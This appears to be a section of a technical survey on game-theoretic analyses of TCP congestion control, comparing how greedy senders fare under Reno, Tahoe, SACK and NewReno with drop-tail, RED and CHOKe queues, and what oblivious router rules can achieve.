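If all ten flows are equally greedy, losses increase with the square of α. In the table, the queue overflows when the ten windows add up to 240 packets, so each flow halves its window from 24 packets to 12. The figures are for flows that never time out, which isolates the effect of α.

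| α of all ten flows | Round trips between overflows | Packets each flow sends in that time | Packets it loses | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 216 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 108 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 54 | 4 | 7.4% |

A loss rate of 7.4 per cent is a minor problem for a sender with good loss recovery. A Reno sender is hurt by the number of packets lost at once, since losing three or more usually causes a timeout. *Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002), a technical report by a partly different team, gives this as the reason why early TCP had to enlarge its window cautiously. A sender that enlarges its window too fast wastes capacity on retransmissions, and the burst of losses may also force it to restart.

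They simulated flows whose available bandwidth varied, and compared AIMD with rules that changed the window by a fixed proportion in both directions, changed it by a fixed amount in both directions, or raised it by a fixed proportion and cut it by a fixed amount. In one test, the two rules that added a fixed number of packets achieved a goodput of 96 per cent of the available bandwidth. The two that grew by a fixed proportion achieved 21 and 38 per cent, because they repeatedly overshot and timed out. These senders used SACK, so a large enough overshoot can cause timeouts even with good loss recovery.

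Fast growth did better in other tests. When bandwidth rose abruptly and stayed high for longer, the rule with proportional changes in both directions reached 89 per cent and AIMD only 77, because AIMD was too slow to use the new capacity. A sender that often finds spare capacity therefore has a legitimate reason to want a larger α. Across all their scenarios, though, Akella and colleagues considered AIMD the clear choice for Reno senders with drop-tail queues. The tests compared rules but did not let senders choose between them, so they are evidence about the harm from overshooting, not about an equilibrium.

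### What a greedy Reno sender gets

In the ten-flow example, nine flows are standard, with windows that climb from 12 to 24 and average 18. If the tenth flow sets α = 2, it loses about two packets at each overflow and Reno halves its window twice, which is equivalent to β = 1/4. Its value in the share formula is then 2 × 1.25/0.75 = 3.33, against 3 for a standard flow. Doubling α therefore raises its share from 10 to 11 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent if it halved its window only once.

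With α = 4, the flow loses about four packets and times out, pausing for an assumed five round trips. It then restarts with windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8, reaches 12, half its old window, and continues with 16, 20 and 24, when the queue overflows again. This cycle takes 13 round trips, in which the greedy flow sends 87 packets and each standard flow sends 234. The greedy flow's share is about 4 per cent. Without timeouts, it would have been 30.8 per cent.

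A selfish sender in this position would choose α = 2, and so would the other nine. In this example, the escalation stops there, because no sender can then gain by being the only one to change α. A flow that returned to α = 1 would fall to 9.1 per cent, and a flow that tried α = 3 would lose about three packets at a time and nearly always time out.

The loss of throughput is modest. Suppose the 240 packets consist of 120 on the link and 120 in the queue. The windows of ten standard flows never total less than 120, so the link is always busy. With ten flows at α = 2, the total falls to 60 after each overflow, and the link is partly idle for about three round trips. It still carries about 94 per cent of its capacity, which gives a price of anarchy of about 1.07.

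If all ten flows used α = 4 instead, they would all time out together and the link would carry only about half of what it could. This would not last, because any one flow could get far more throughput by lowering its α and avoiding the timeouts. Reno's poor loss recovery protects the network because a sender that overshoots suffers most of the harm itself, unlike in Shenker's model of a first-in, first-out queue.

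The value α = 2 is specific to this example and does not estimate the equilibrium in the simulations of Akella and colleagues. The example assumes that all flows have the same round-trip time, lose packets at the same moments and lose exactly α packets each time. Real losses are more random. A flow with α = 2 would sometimes lose three or four packets and time out, which should favour a smaller α, but a flow with α = 4 would sometimes lose only one and avoid a timeout.

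### Tahoe

Tahoe restarts from a window of one packet after any loss, but usually without waiting for the retransmission timer to expire. Because a single loss already causes this restart, losing two or four packets slows it only a little more.

If all ten senders use Tahoe and one doubles its α, each standard flow's window peaks at about 22 and the greedy flow's at about 41. Between two overflows, each standard flow sends 213 packets and the greedy flow sends 372, about 16 per cent of the total. With α = 4, the greedy flow sends about a quarter. Its share of the goodput would be a little lower, because Tahoe retransmits some packets that have already arrived. Very heavy losses would make Tahoe time out as well.

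Restarting from one packet is thus a weak deterrent by itself, and most of the restraint comes from the pause. In these examples, the greedy Tahoe flow keeps most of the gain predicted by the formula without timeouts, while the Reno flow loses nearly all of it at α = 2 and ends up well below a standard share at α = 4. Akella and colleagues accordingly describe the favourable case as Reno-style recovery together with drop-tail queues, rather than old versions of TCP in general.

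### Refusing to back off

Timeouts restrain a high β less directly. A Reno sender with α = 1 and β = 0.9 adds only one packet per round trip, so it loses about one packet at each overflow, and Reno recovers well from a single loss. Against nine standard flows, it would get the full 41.3 per cent share that the formula predicts. If it also doubled its α, it would lose two packets at a time and back off twice, to 81 per cent of its window, and its share would rise only to 41.4 per cent. A greedy sender who can choose both parameters should therefore raise β and leave α roughly where it is.

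If all ten flows choose β = 0.9, each flow's window falls from 24 packets to 21.6 and is back at 24 after 2.4 round trips. The windows never add up to less than 216, so the link is always busy, and flows lose about 1.8 per cent of their packets. Total goodput is about the same as with ten standard flows. But the queue, which can hold 120 packets, never holds fewer than 96, so every flow's packets face nearly the maximum queueing delay and a new flow starts with little room in the queue.

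β has a limit too. At β = 0.96, each flow cuts its window by about one packet and regains it in a single round trip, so the queue overflows again while senders are still repairing the previous loss. Reno then times out because a window loses several packets or the queue drops the retransmitted packet. At β = 1, the windows never shrink and the queue never drains. With Reno and drop-tail, senders could therefore probably raise α only a little before timeouts stopped them, but could raise β almost to 1.

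Whether this outcome is efficient therefore depends on the definition. A high β wastes little of the link's capacity, but a payoff that counts only goodput leaves out the delay. Shenker's selfish users, who also disliked long queues, would have judged the same outcome much more harshly.

### How far "reasonably efficient" reaches

The favourable result applies to senders who change only α and β. A selfish sender could also shorten its retransmission timer, so that it loses less time to each timeout, or replace Reno's recovery with a better version. Installing SACK is legitimate, and it reduces what a sender loses when the network drops its packets, so the sender can then use a larger α. A sender can also open several connections at once without changing its software, and a later study of this strategy reached a less reassuring conclusion.

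The game also has only one bottleneck, so it cannot produce the collapse from undelivered packets that worried Floyd and Fall. The choice of α and β matters mainly to long transfers. *Exploring Congestion Control* points out that most Internet flows carry only a few packets. Such a flow may finish in slow start, before either parameter takes effect. It then gains nothing from a greedy setting, but its packets must still pass through any queue built up by long, greedy flows.

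The most serious limit is that the result no longer applied to most senders. Akella and colleagues concluded that "the Internet of the past" could have remained stable with greedy users, but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable. The vulnerability extends even to NewReno, which also repairs several losses without a timeout. According to Christin and colleagues, Akella and colleagues found its equilibria to be similar to SACK's. By 2004, NewReno and SACK together accounted for the overwhelming majority of traffic. Engineers had introduced both to spare well-behaved senders needless timeouts, but this also removed most of what had restrained greedy Reno senders.

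## The 2002 TCP Game: SACK senders and RED queues

A SACK sender that overshoots a full drop-tail queue loses about as many packets as a Reno sender with the same settings, but it can identify the missing packets and resend them without stopping. In the example with ten flows, a Reno sender that raised α to 4 got about 4 per cent of the link because it timed out at every overflow. With SACK, the same sender halves its window once and keeps sending, so it gets nearly all of the 30.8 per cent that the formula without timeouts predicts. The only direct penalty is that it resends about four packets per overflow instead of one.

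### No reason to stop raising α

For SACK senders who keep the same β, the formula for sender i's goodput is c × α_i/(A + α_i), where c is the link's capacity and A is the sum of the other senders' values of α. Its slope, c × A/(A + α_i)², is positive for every value of α_i, so raising α_i always increases the sender's goodput if the others keep theirs fixed. If nine flows keep α = 1, the tenth gets 10 per cent of the link with α = 1, 53 per cent with α = 10 and 85 per cent with α = 50.

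The incentive to raise α remains after the other senders raise theirs. Once all ten flows use α = 50, each again gets 10 per cent of the link. A sender that returned to α = 1 would then get 1/451, or about 0.2 per cent, while one that moved to α = 100 would get 18.2 per cent. Doubling α from 1 to 2 at the start gave the same share, because shares depend only on the ratios between the senders' values.

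Under the formula, therefore, there is strictly no equilibrium at any finite α. Christin and colleagues report the result of the TCP Game as a limit in which α grows to infinity while β stays fixed. If the software imposed a maximum α, every sender would choose it. In *Oblivious AQM and Nash Equilibria*, Dutta, Goel and Heidemann (2003) found that there is also no equilibrium under drop-tail or RED when senders transmit at random moments and choose only their average rate.

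The gain from a small increase in α does shrink as all the flows' α rises. A sender that adds one more packet per round trip gains 8.2 percentage points when all ten flows have α = 1, but less than 0.2 points when all have α = 50.

### Backing off less and less

With α fixed, a flow's share is proportional to (1 + β)/(1 − β). This ratio is 3 for the standard β of 0.5, 19 for 0.9 and 199 for 0.99. Against nine standard flows, a sender with β = 0.9 gets 41 per cent of the link and one with β = 0.99 gets 88 per cent, so selfish senders raise β towards 1.

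Reno senders have the same incentive until timeouts limit them, at about β = 0.96 in the ten-flow example. A SACK sender can go further because it can repair several losses at once.

At β = 1 there is no steady state. Suppose the ten windows total 240 packets, which is all the path can hold, and each window grows by one packet per round trip and never shrinks. After 24 round trips they total 480 packets, and about half don't fit. The loss rate keeps rising until the senders time out or reach the limit set by the receiver's memory.

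### What the escalation wastes

The formula for independent losses gives a rough idea of the damage. Solved for the loss rate, it is

p = α(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)w²),

where w is a flow's average window. If all flows change their settings together, each still has the same share of the same path, so w stays about the same. The table uses w = 20.

| Setting of all flows | Loss rate | Packets sent per 100 delivered |
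|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.5 (standard) | 0.4% | 100 |
| α = 10, β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 104 |
| α = 50, β = 0.5 | 19% | 123 |
| α = 1, β = 0.9 | 2.4% | 102 |
| α = 1, β = 0.99 | 25% | 133 |

At α = 50 the network drops almost a fifth of all packets, although no sender has a larger share than it had at α = 1.

SACK senders resend mainly what the queue has dropped, so a single bottleneck can stay full of useful data even at a loss rate of 19 per cent. The equilibrium is therefore not necessarily congestion collapse, although Christin and colleagues think that SACK senders would in effect turn off congestion control and that the network would probably collapse completely. The waste occurs on the links before the bottleneck, which carry 123 packets for every 100 that get through it. If those links are also congested, the extra packets displace other people's traffic, as in Floyd and Fall's collapse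 from undelivered packets, which a game with a single bottleneck cannot show.

The formula is also doubtful at such loss rates. It assumes that the window climbs steadily, loses one packet at the top and then shrinks. With α = 50 and an average of 20, the window would have to swing between 13 and 27 packets, climbing back in about a quarter of a round trip. A sender needs about a round trip to detect a loss, so it cannot react that quickly. By this measure, the formula becomes doubtful above α = 13, the value at which a climb takes one round trip. The figure of 19 per cent is best read as meaning only that the loss rate would be very high.

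Losses this heavy also bring back timeouts, because a SACK sender must wait for its timer when the network drops a retransmitted packet. At a loss rate of 19 per cent, a sender with a window of 20 loses about four packets per round trip. The chance that all four retransmissions arrive is 44 per cent, so most repairs would end in a timeout. At α = 10, the sender loses less than one packet per round trip and 96 per cent of its retransmissions arrive. SACK senders would therefore probably stop raising α at some finite value, well above the value of about 2 at which the Reno senders stopped.

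They would also do more harm to others on the way. At a loss rate of 19 per cent, a sender that still uses α = 1 and β = 1/2 has an average window of less than three packets. That is too few to produce three duplicate acknowledgements, so nearly every loss causes a timeout, while a greedy sender with a window of 20 can often repair its losses. The honest sender therefore suffers most here, whereas under Reno and drop-tail the sender that overshoots does.

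### How RED softens the penalty

Overshooting hurts a sender less under RED than under drop-tail. Because RED spreads its drops over all arriving packets, a greedy flow loses more packets in total than an honest one, but it seldom loses several from the same window.

Suppose that in the ten-flow example with RED queues, one sender uses α = 4, the other nine are standard, and the ten windows add up to 180 packets on average. The greedy flow's window then averages about 33 packets and each of the others about 16, which corresponds to a loss rate of 0.6 per cent. At that rate, the greedy flow loses three or more packets from one window less than once in 1,000 round trips. This is rare enough that even a greedy Reno sender gets about 18 per cent of the link, compared with 4 per cent for the same setting under drop-tail.

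For a SACK sender, RED reduces the gain from greed. With α = 4, its share is about 18 per cent, instead of 31 per cent under drop-tail. The same greed also causes fewer losses under RED. When all ten flows had α = 4 and lost packets together in a drop-tail queue, the loss rate was 7.4 per cent. With independent losses and the same average window of 18, it would be 1.9 per cent. RED thus removes the main deterrent to greed for senders that recover badly from losses, and somewhat weakens the incentive for those that recover well. The incentive remains because a flow's share still rises with the square root of its α.

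With the settings in Floyd and Jacobson's simulation, RED can drop at most about one packet in 25 before the average queue reaches the maximum threshold. Senders with an average window of 20 and β = 1/2 produce that loss rate when α is about 11. If they are greedier, the average queue passes the threshold, and the router drops every arriving packet until the average falls again. The losses then come in bursts, which Reno handles badly. Reno senders behind a RED queue should therefore reach a limit too, but probably at a much higher α than with drop-tail.

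### Recovery schemes and queues compared

Akella and colleagues found that the equilibria for SACK are very inefficient with both drop-tail and RED. Some later summaries are less specific. In *A game theoretic comparison of TCP and digital fountain based protocols*, López, Fernández and Cholvi (2007) mention that the TCP Game covers several kinds of queue, but attribute the inefficiency to the most recent versions of TCP. This describes SACK fairly, but doesn't explain what happens to Reno senders when RED replaces drop-tail. In their abstract, Akella and colleagues describe Reno's equilibria as reasonably efficient only in combination with drop-tail, and don't assess Reno with RED.

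| Loss recovery | Drop-tail | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Reno | Reasonably efficient | No verdict in the abstract; probably worse than with drop-tail |
| NewReno | Similar to SACK | Similar to SACK |
| SACK | Very inefficient | Very inefficient |

The NewReno entries are based on the remark by Christin and colleagues, in which they do not distinguish between the queues. NewReno resembles SACK for β because a sender with α = 1 loses about one packet per overflow, and both repair a single loss in the same way.

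This is less obvious for α, because NewReno repairs only one lost packet per round trip and cannot enlarge its window while doing so. Suppose a NewReno sender in the ten-flow example uses α = 4, loses four packets at each overflow and spends three extra round trips on repairs. It gets about 22 per cent of the link, compared with 31 per cent for SACK and 4 per cent for Reno, so it still gains a lot from being greedy. With α = 10, repairs take up most of the time between overflows, and its share falls to about 13 per cent, compared with 53 for SACK. NewReno does have a limit in this simplified model, so "similar" probably holds best for moderate values of α, or for queues that don't drop a greedy sender's packets in one burst.

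NewReno also performed close to SACK in measurements of ordinary senders. *Multimedia Satellite Networks and TCP/IP Traffic Transport* (2016) found that the two used long-distance links about equally efficiently and that both tolerated losses much better than Reno. SACK could even do worse than NewReno under extreme congestion. A SACK sender waits to retransmit until it estimates that few enough packets are left in the network, which can delay its repairs after very heavy losses.

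### Was AIMD tied to primitive recovery?

If timeouts made cautious growth worthwhile, better loss recovery should make faster growth attractive even to engineers who want the whole network to run well. In *Exploring Congestion Control*, Akella and colleagues tested this by simulating ten identical flows on a link whose available bandwidth followed 13 patterns, including constant rates, sudden jumps, random walks and competition from many short transfers. For each pattern, they calculated how far each rule's goodput fell short of the best rule's.

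With Reno and drop-tail, the two rules that enlarged the window by a fixed proportion fell short by an average of about 26 percentage points. With SACK and drop-tail, the one that also shrank the window by a fixed proportion fell short by only 1 point, and the other by 5. AIMD fell short by 2, so the first rule now did slightly better than AIMD.

Their comparison of different AIMD settings is closer to the choice in the TCP Game. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points, calculated from their totals. Each column has its own benchmark, the best of nine AIMD settings for each pattern, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

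| Setting of all ten flows | Reno, drop-tail | Reno, RED | SACK, drop-tail | SACK, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| α = 2, β = 0.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| α = 3, β = 0.5 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| α = 3, β = 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Reno with drop-tail was the only combination in which a larger α lost the flows much goodput. In the other three, α = 3 did better than the standard setting, partly because the flows could take up new capacity sooner. The results for Reno with RED suggest that changing the queue is enough to remove the penalty for moderately faster growth. They don't establish where selfish Reno senders would stop raising α, because α = 3 is still a modest value and all ten flows always changed their settings together, so the simulations don't measure what a single sender gains by deviating.

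In a test where routers marked packets to warn of congestion instead of dropping them, senders no longer had to lose data to congestion, and all four rules achieved nearly the same goodput, even with Reno. This also indicates that the faster rules had been held back mostly by the damage from losses.

AIMD still had low delays, low loss rates and high fairness in almost every setting, and Akella and colleagues considered it the clear choice for anyone who valued those properties and wanted only reasonable goodput. With drop-tail queues, SACK's better loss recovery made the other rules less fair. A Reno flow that had taken too much of the link would eventually time out and have to start again, whereas a SACK flow could keep its advantage for longer.

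So only the goodput argument for AIMD depended on primitive loss recovery, but goodput is all that players in the TCP Game care about. A selfish sender with SACK had therefore lost its main reason to use AIMD, although an engineer choosing one rule for everybody in 2002 still had good reasons to pick it.

A different queue could restore that reason. Akella and colleagues also tested deficit round robin, a form of fair queueing that serves the flows in turn and needs less computation. With this queue, AIMD had the best goodput with SACK as well, and the two rules with proportional growth fell short by about 6 and 11 points on average. A flow that overshot now bore its own losses and could no longer take capacity from the others.

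### The Internet of the past and of 2002

The contrast Akella and colleagues drew between a stable past and a vulnerable present rests mainly on the difference between Reno and its successors, and does not depend on RED. In *Exploring Congestion Control* they described RED as widely implemented in routers but were unsure how many operators had turned it on. Since SACK also does badly with drop-tail, their warning about the Internet of 2002 would stand even if no routers had used RED.

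The favourable result for Reno applies to a fairly short period, between its release in 1990 and the spread of NewReno and SACK, because the earlier Tahoe deterred greedy senders much less. An equilibrium among senders who all use Reno is also little guide to what happens when senders can choose their method of loss recovery.

The retransmission timer was another weak point. López and colleagues simulated a link of 100 kilobits per second with room for ten packets in its queue. Honest senders followed TCP, and selfish ones fixed their timer at 0.4 seconds. An honest sender always gained by turning selfish, no matter how many others already had. But when all were selfish, each got much less than when all were honest. Much of the capacity went to duplicate packets, as in the collapse of 1986.

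This example is extreme. With 1,000-byte packets, a full queue on such a slow link takes 0.8 seconds to empty, so a 0.4-second timer is bound to expire for packets that are still waiting in the queue. On a faster link the same timer might do little harm. Still, the simulation contradicts any general claim that older versions of TCP were safe from greedy users. Akella and colleagues made a narrower claim about senders who change only α and β, and for those senders the difference between Reno and SACK is convincing.

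## The stateless repair of 2002, based on CHOKe

Fair queueing would restrain greedy SACK senders, but Akella and colleagues reported that "a very simple stateless mechanism based on CHOKe" is enough to restore the efficiency of the equilibria. CHOKe is a rule for dropping packets from an ordinary first-in, first-out queue.

### A random comparison

*CHOKe* (Pan, Prabhakar and Psounis, 2000) describes a queue designed to be almost as simple as RED while still restraining flows that take too much. The flows that send the most usually have the most packets in the queue, so a router can find them by sampling the queue, without keeping a separate record.

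Like RED, CHOKe keeps a moving average of the queue length and has a minimum and a maximum threshold. When a packet arrives, the router does the following:

1. If the average is below the minimum, it admits the packet.
2. Otherwise, it picks one packet at random from the queue. If both packets belong to the same flow, it drops both.
3. If they belong to different flows, the queued packet stays where it is, and the router drops the arriving one with the probability RED would use. Above the maximum threshold, this probability is 1.

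If a flow owns a fraction f of the queued packets, a random pick hits one of them with probability f, so this is also the chance that an arriving packet of that flow finds a match. Each match costs the flow two packets. If r is RED's drop probability, the flow loses an average of

2f + (1 − f)r

packets for each packet it sends, as Tang, Wang and Low, in *Understanding CHOKe*, calculated.

Suppose r is 2 per cent. If a flow holds 10 per cent of the queue and sends 100 packets, about 10 of them match, and CHOKe drops both packets in each match, which removes 20. RED randomly drops about 2 of the other 90, so the flow loses 22 packets. A flow that holds 50 per cent of the queue loses 100 packets to 50 matches and one more to a random drop. It loses packets slightly faster than it sends them, so its share of the queue must shrink. No flow can therefore hold more than half of the queue for long.

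CHOKe adds little work to RED. The hardest step is removing a packet from the middle of a queue. Pan and colleagues suggested setting a bit on the packet instead and discarding the packet when it reaches the front. A Linux patch, *[PATCH] CHOKe flow scheduler (0.7)*, implements the random comparison as one additional step in RED.

### One sender that ignores losses

Pan and colleagues simulated 32 TCP flows and one UDP flow on a link of 1 megabit per second. The UDP sender transmitted at twice the link's capacity and ignored all losses. With drop-tail or RED, it took more than 95 per cent of the link and left about 50 kilobits per second for all the TCP flows to share. With CHOKe, it got about 250 kilobits per second and the TCP flows got 750. Matches caused 85 per cent of the UDP flow's losses, while random drops caused 70 per cent of the TCP flows' losses.

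This is a large improvement, but an equal share would have been only 30 kilobits per second. Pan and colleagues also varied the UDP sender's rate, with lower thresholds of 30 and 60 packets. The third column of the table follows from the drop rates they reported, and the last column comes from a formula they derived for a simplified version of CHOKe.

| UDP sending rate (kbit/s) | Packets dropped | Delivered (kbit/s) | Delivered according to the formula (kbit/s) |
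|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 77 | 83 |
| 500 | 57.3% | 214 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 74.1% | 259 | 333 |
| 3,000 | 92.4% | 228 | 429 |
| 10,000 | 98.3% | 170 | 476 |

Of these rates, 1,000 kilobits per second, the full capacity of the link, would give a UDP sender the most throughput. The sender would lose three quarters of its packets but still get more than eight times an equal share. CHOKe makes extreme sending rates pointless, but a sender still gains by sending at more than an equal share.

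The simplified version compares each arriving packet with the one at the front of the queue, and assumes that packets arrive at random moments. Let x be a flow's sending rate, c the link's capacity and q the fraction of the time that the front packet belongs to the flow. A fraction q of its arrivals find a match and each match removes two packets, so the flow delivers x(1 − 2q). The link is also serving the flow for a fraction q of the time, so it delivers cq. Setting the two equal gives

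q = x/(c + 2x).

The flow's throughput, cx/(c + 2x), rises towards half of the link's capacity as its sending rate increases. In the simulations, throughput fell at high rates instead. Pan and colleagues explained that a packet at the front of the real queue has already survived many comparisons, so it is less likely to belong to the UDP flow than a packet picked at random.

CHOKe also limits the collapse from undelivered packets that Floyd and Fall had described. In another simulation, a UDP sender transmitted 2 megabits per second over two congested links in a row, with the second link half as fast as the first. About 740 kilobits per second got through the first link and 333 through the second. The 407 kilobits per second lost between them wasted about a fifth of the first link's capacity.

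### The leaky queue

Tang and colleagues worked out in detail why the UDP flow's throughput falls. In a normal first-in, first-out queue, a flow's share of the link equals its share of the queue. CHOKe's queue is leaky because CHOKe can drop packets before they reach the front, so a flow can fill nearly half of the queue and deliver almost nothing.

For example, a link transmits 125 packets per second and its queue holds 100. A UDP sender transmits 1,000 packets per second, and each packet takes half a second to reach the front of the queue. During that time, 500 more packets arrive from the same flow, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing the waiting packet to be dropped. The waiting packet survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A packet from a TCP flow that sends 4 packets per second faces only two such arrivals, so it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving.

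If the UDP sender doubles its rate, its packets have to survive 1,000 comparisons, and the probability falls to 0.004 per cent. It sends twice as many packets, but each is about 150 times less likely to arrive. The wait can't fall to zero, because the link still has to send the other flows' packets one at a time. Tang and colleagues used this to prove that the UDP flow's share of the link approaches zero as its sending rate grows without limit.

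Their model closely matched simulations of 12 to 64 TCP flows and one UDP flow, whose rate ranged from a tenth of the link's capacity to ten times that capacity. It even matched where the packets were in the queue, with UDP packets concentrated near the back at high UDP rates. However, the UDP flow's share approaches zero only as its rate grows without bound. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, a UDP flow sending at ten times the link's capacity still got 17 per cent of it. The model also covers only one sender that ignores losses.

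### Several offenders at once

CHOKe performed much worse when Pan and colleagues added four more UDP flows. The five together filled nearly the whole queue, but each held only about 20 per cent of it, so matches removed about 40 per cent of each flow's packets. If each flow sends 1 megabit per second, 3 of the 5 megabits per second remain after the matches, three times what the link can carry. The router has to remove the excess with drops that also hit the TCP flows. In the simulation, the UDP flows' total throughput rose steadily with their sending rate, and the TCP flows got almost nothing.

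The remedy was to compare each arriving packet with several queued packets and drop all that match, together with the arriving one. With m comparisons, a flow loses an average of

mf + 1 − (1 − f)^m

packets to matches for each packet it sends. The first term counts the queued packets and the rest is the chance of losing the arriving one.

| Flow's share of the queue | Lost per 100 sent, 1 comparison | 2 comparisons | 4 comparisons |
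|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| 10% | 20 | 39 | 74 |
| 20% | 40 | 76 | 139 |

A value above 100 means that the flow cannot keep that share of the queue. Four comparisons are therefore enough to push five UDP flows below 20 per cent each, and in the simulation they gave the TCP flows much more throughput. But if ten honest flows share a link and the router makes four comparisons, each flow holds about 10 per cent of the queue and loses 74 of every 100 packets.

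*Stochastic Stability in Internet Router Congestion Games* (Chung and Pyrga, 2009) pointed out that the number of comparisons must change with the number of greedy flows. A stateless router doesn't track that number. Pan and colleagues used the average queue length as a substitute. They divided the range between the thresholds into several regions and made more comparisons in the higher ones. This worked well against the five UDP flows. But a long queue shows only that the link is congested, which many honest flows can also cause.

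### CHOKe and greedy TCP senders

Pan and colleagues designed CHOKe for a link where most senders slow down after losses and a few do not. In the TCP Game, all senders respond to losses and all are greedy, so a repair has to remove the advantage of being slightly greedier than everyone else.

The formula for independent losses gives a rough idea of how far plain CHOKe goes towards this. A flow's average window is proportional to √(α/p), where p is its loss rate. RED gives all flows the same p, so a sender needs α = 4 to get twice an honest flow's window. Under CHOKe, a flow with twice the window also has about twice the loss rate, so the sender needs α = 8. Its share of the link rises with the cube root of α instead of the square root. The table adds CHOKe to the earlier figures for one greedy flow among nine standard ones, leaving out timeouts and CHOKe's random drops.

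| Greedy flow's setting | Drop-tail, all flows lose together | RED | CHOKe |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 0.5 | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| α = 4, β = 0.5 | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| α = 50, β = 0.5 | 85% | 44% | 29% |
| α = 1, β = 0.9 | 41% | 22% | 17% |

CHOKe reduces the gain from greed but does not eliminate it. Making more comparisons does not help, because it increases the losses of honest and greedy flows by roughly the same factor. Timeouts would stop the escalation sooner than the table suggests. Matches occur only while the average queue is above the minimum threshold, and during that time a flow with 29 per cent of the queue loses more than half of its packets. Even a SACK sender would then usually have to wait for its retransmission timer to expire.

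The same bursts of losses harm honest senders when only a few flows share the link. With ten equal flows, each loses about 20 per cent of its packets while CHOKe is comparing packets. A sender with a window of 18 packets then loses three or four in one round trip, enough to make TCP Reno time out. With 100 flows, each would lose only 2 per cent, so plain CHOKe suits links shared by many flows much better.

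Both problems arise because the penalty grows only in proportion to a flow's share of the queue. A slightly different rule can make it grow much more steeply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the router picks 20 queued packets and drops the arriving packet only if at least six of them belong to the same flow as the arriving packet.

| Flow's share of the queue | Chance of a drop, plain CHOKe | Chance of a drop, six matches out of 20 |
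|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 58% |

A flow with an equal share now loses few packets, while one with twice that share has packets dropped about as often as before. To have twice the window of nine honest flows, a sender would need an α of about 80.

A steep penalty also gives senders a reason to be less aggressive when all of them are already greedy. If one of ten equally greedy flows halves its α, its window shrinks by only about a tenth, but its loss rate falls by almost 40 per cent. The flow could benefit from this when losses often lead to timeouts. With drop-tail and synchronised losses, the same change would lose it nearly half of its share.

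The mechanism Akella and colleagues tested was also a modified version of CHOKe. They claimed that it restores efficiency, which is plausible because a small change to the rule can remove most of the gain from a larger α or β. Chung and Pyrga summarised the result more cautiously, saying that the variant achieves "some measure" of network efficiency, provided that all flows use TCP.

That condition matters because CHOKe relies on TCP's own reaction to losses to reduce a sender's throughput. A program that never retransmits and never waits for a timer avoids most of that reduction, which is how the UDP sender could lose three quarters of its packets and still get a quarter of the link. The efficient equilibrium is therefore evidence about AIMD senders that vary two parameters, not about senders that replace TCP's reaction to loss altogether.

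### Can matching replace fair queueing?

Fair queueing does not depend on how a sender reacts to losses. In the simulation with one UDP flow and 32 TCP flows, it would have held the UDP flow to about 3 per cent of the link, against 25 per cent under CHOKe. Pan and colleagues aimed only to approximate this with much less work for the router. They considered fair queueing too demanding for fast routers, and noted that even a simpler version, which sorts flows into a fixed set of queues, needed 1,000 to 2,000 queues in a typical router to perform nearly as well.

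A user can also easily evade CHOKe by splitting traffic over several connections. A user whose single flow holds half of the queue loses almost all its packets. If the same packets are split evenly among ten flows, each flow holds 5 per cent of the queue and loses about 10 per cent of its packets to matches. Fair queueing has a similar weakness if it counts each connection as a separate user. Under either method, a router could prevent this by treating all traffic between a source and a destination as one flow, as Demers and colleagues did.

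For ordinary TCP senders with one connection each, the case against heavy-weight scheduling is fairly strong. It is much weaker for a link with several senders that ignore losses, because the router must then guess how many there are. Pan and colleagues analysed another variant, in which the router remembers which flows it most recently admitted packets from and drops any arriving packet from those flows. In their example, four flows send packets at random moments, one of them seven times as fast as each of the others. The fast flow gets 70 per cent of the link if the router remembers no flows, 44 per cent if it remembers one, and 32 per cent if it remembers two. If it remembers three, each flow gets exactly a quarter, because the router can only admit their packets in turn. Perfect fairness requires the router to remember all the flows but one, which is nearly the record that CHOKe was meant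 to avoid.

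## How much a router must know about flows, 2003 to 2013

The modified CHOKe of 2002 kept no records, but it still checked whether two packets came from the same flow and relied on senders that react to losses as TCP does. Dutta and colleagues asked what a router could achieve without that check when senders follow no particular protocol. They thought the TCP Game, whose players change only α and β, covered just some of the selfish users a router might face.

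A router rule is called oblivious if it ignores which flow a packet belongs to. It can only set one drop probability for all flows, based on the queue length or the total traffic. Such rules use few router resources, and a user can't evade them by splitting traffic over several flows or forging source addresses, but they can't single out a greedy sender for punishment.

### The condition for an equilibrium

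Suppose n senders share a link that can carry an average of one packet per unit of time. Each sender transmits at random moments (a Poisson process) and freely chooses its average rate λ_i. The rates add up to the load Λ. The router drops each packet with probability p(Λ), so sender i's goodput is λ_i(1 − p(Λ)).

If the sender raises its rate slightly, a fraction 1 − p of the extra packets arrive. But the higher load also raises p for all the packets it was already sending, which costs it λ_i × p′(Λ), where p′ is the slope of the drop probability. The sender has no reason to change its rate when the gain and the cost are equal. If all senders choose the same rate, Λ/n, this gives the condition

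p′(Λ)/(1 − p(Λ)) = n/Λ.

When there are n senders, a small percentage increase in load must reduce the fraction of packets delivered by n times that percentage. With ten senders, 0.1 per cent more load must reduce that fraction by 1 per cent. The penalty has to be this steep because a sender who speeds up bears only a tenth of the damage.

Total goodput is the load times the fraction delivered, so in this example it falls by about 0.9 per cent when the load rises by 0.1 per cent. An oblivious rule can therefore have an equilibrium only where increasing the load reduces total goodput.

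Under drop-tail, there is no such point. If the router has room for B packets, including the one it is sending, total goodput is

1 − 1/(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^B),

which always rises with the load. Suppose ten senders each transmit at a rate of 0.2, so that the load is 2 and the router drops about half of the packets. A sender that doubles its rate raises the load to 2.2 and its own share of the link from 10 to 18 per cent. The same reasoning applies at any load.

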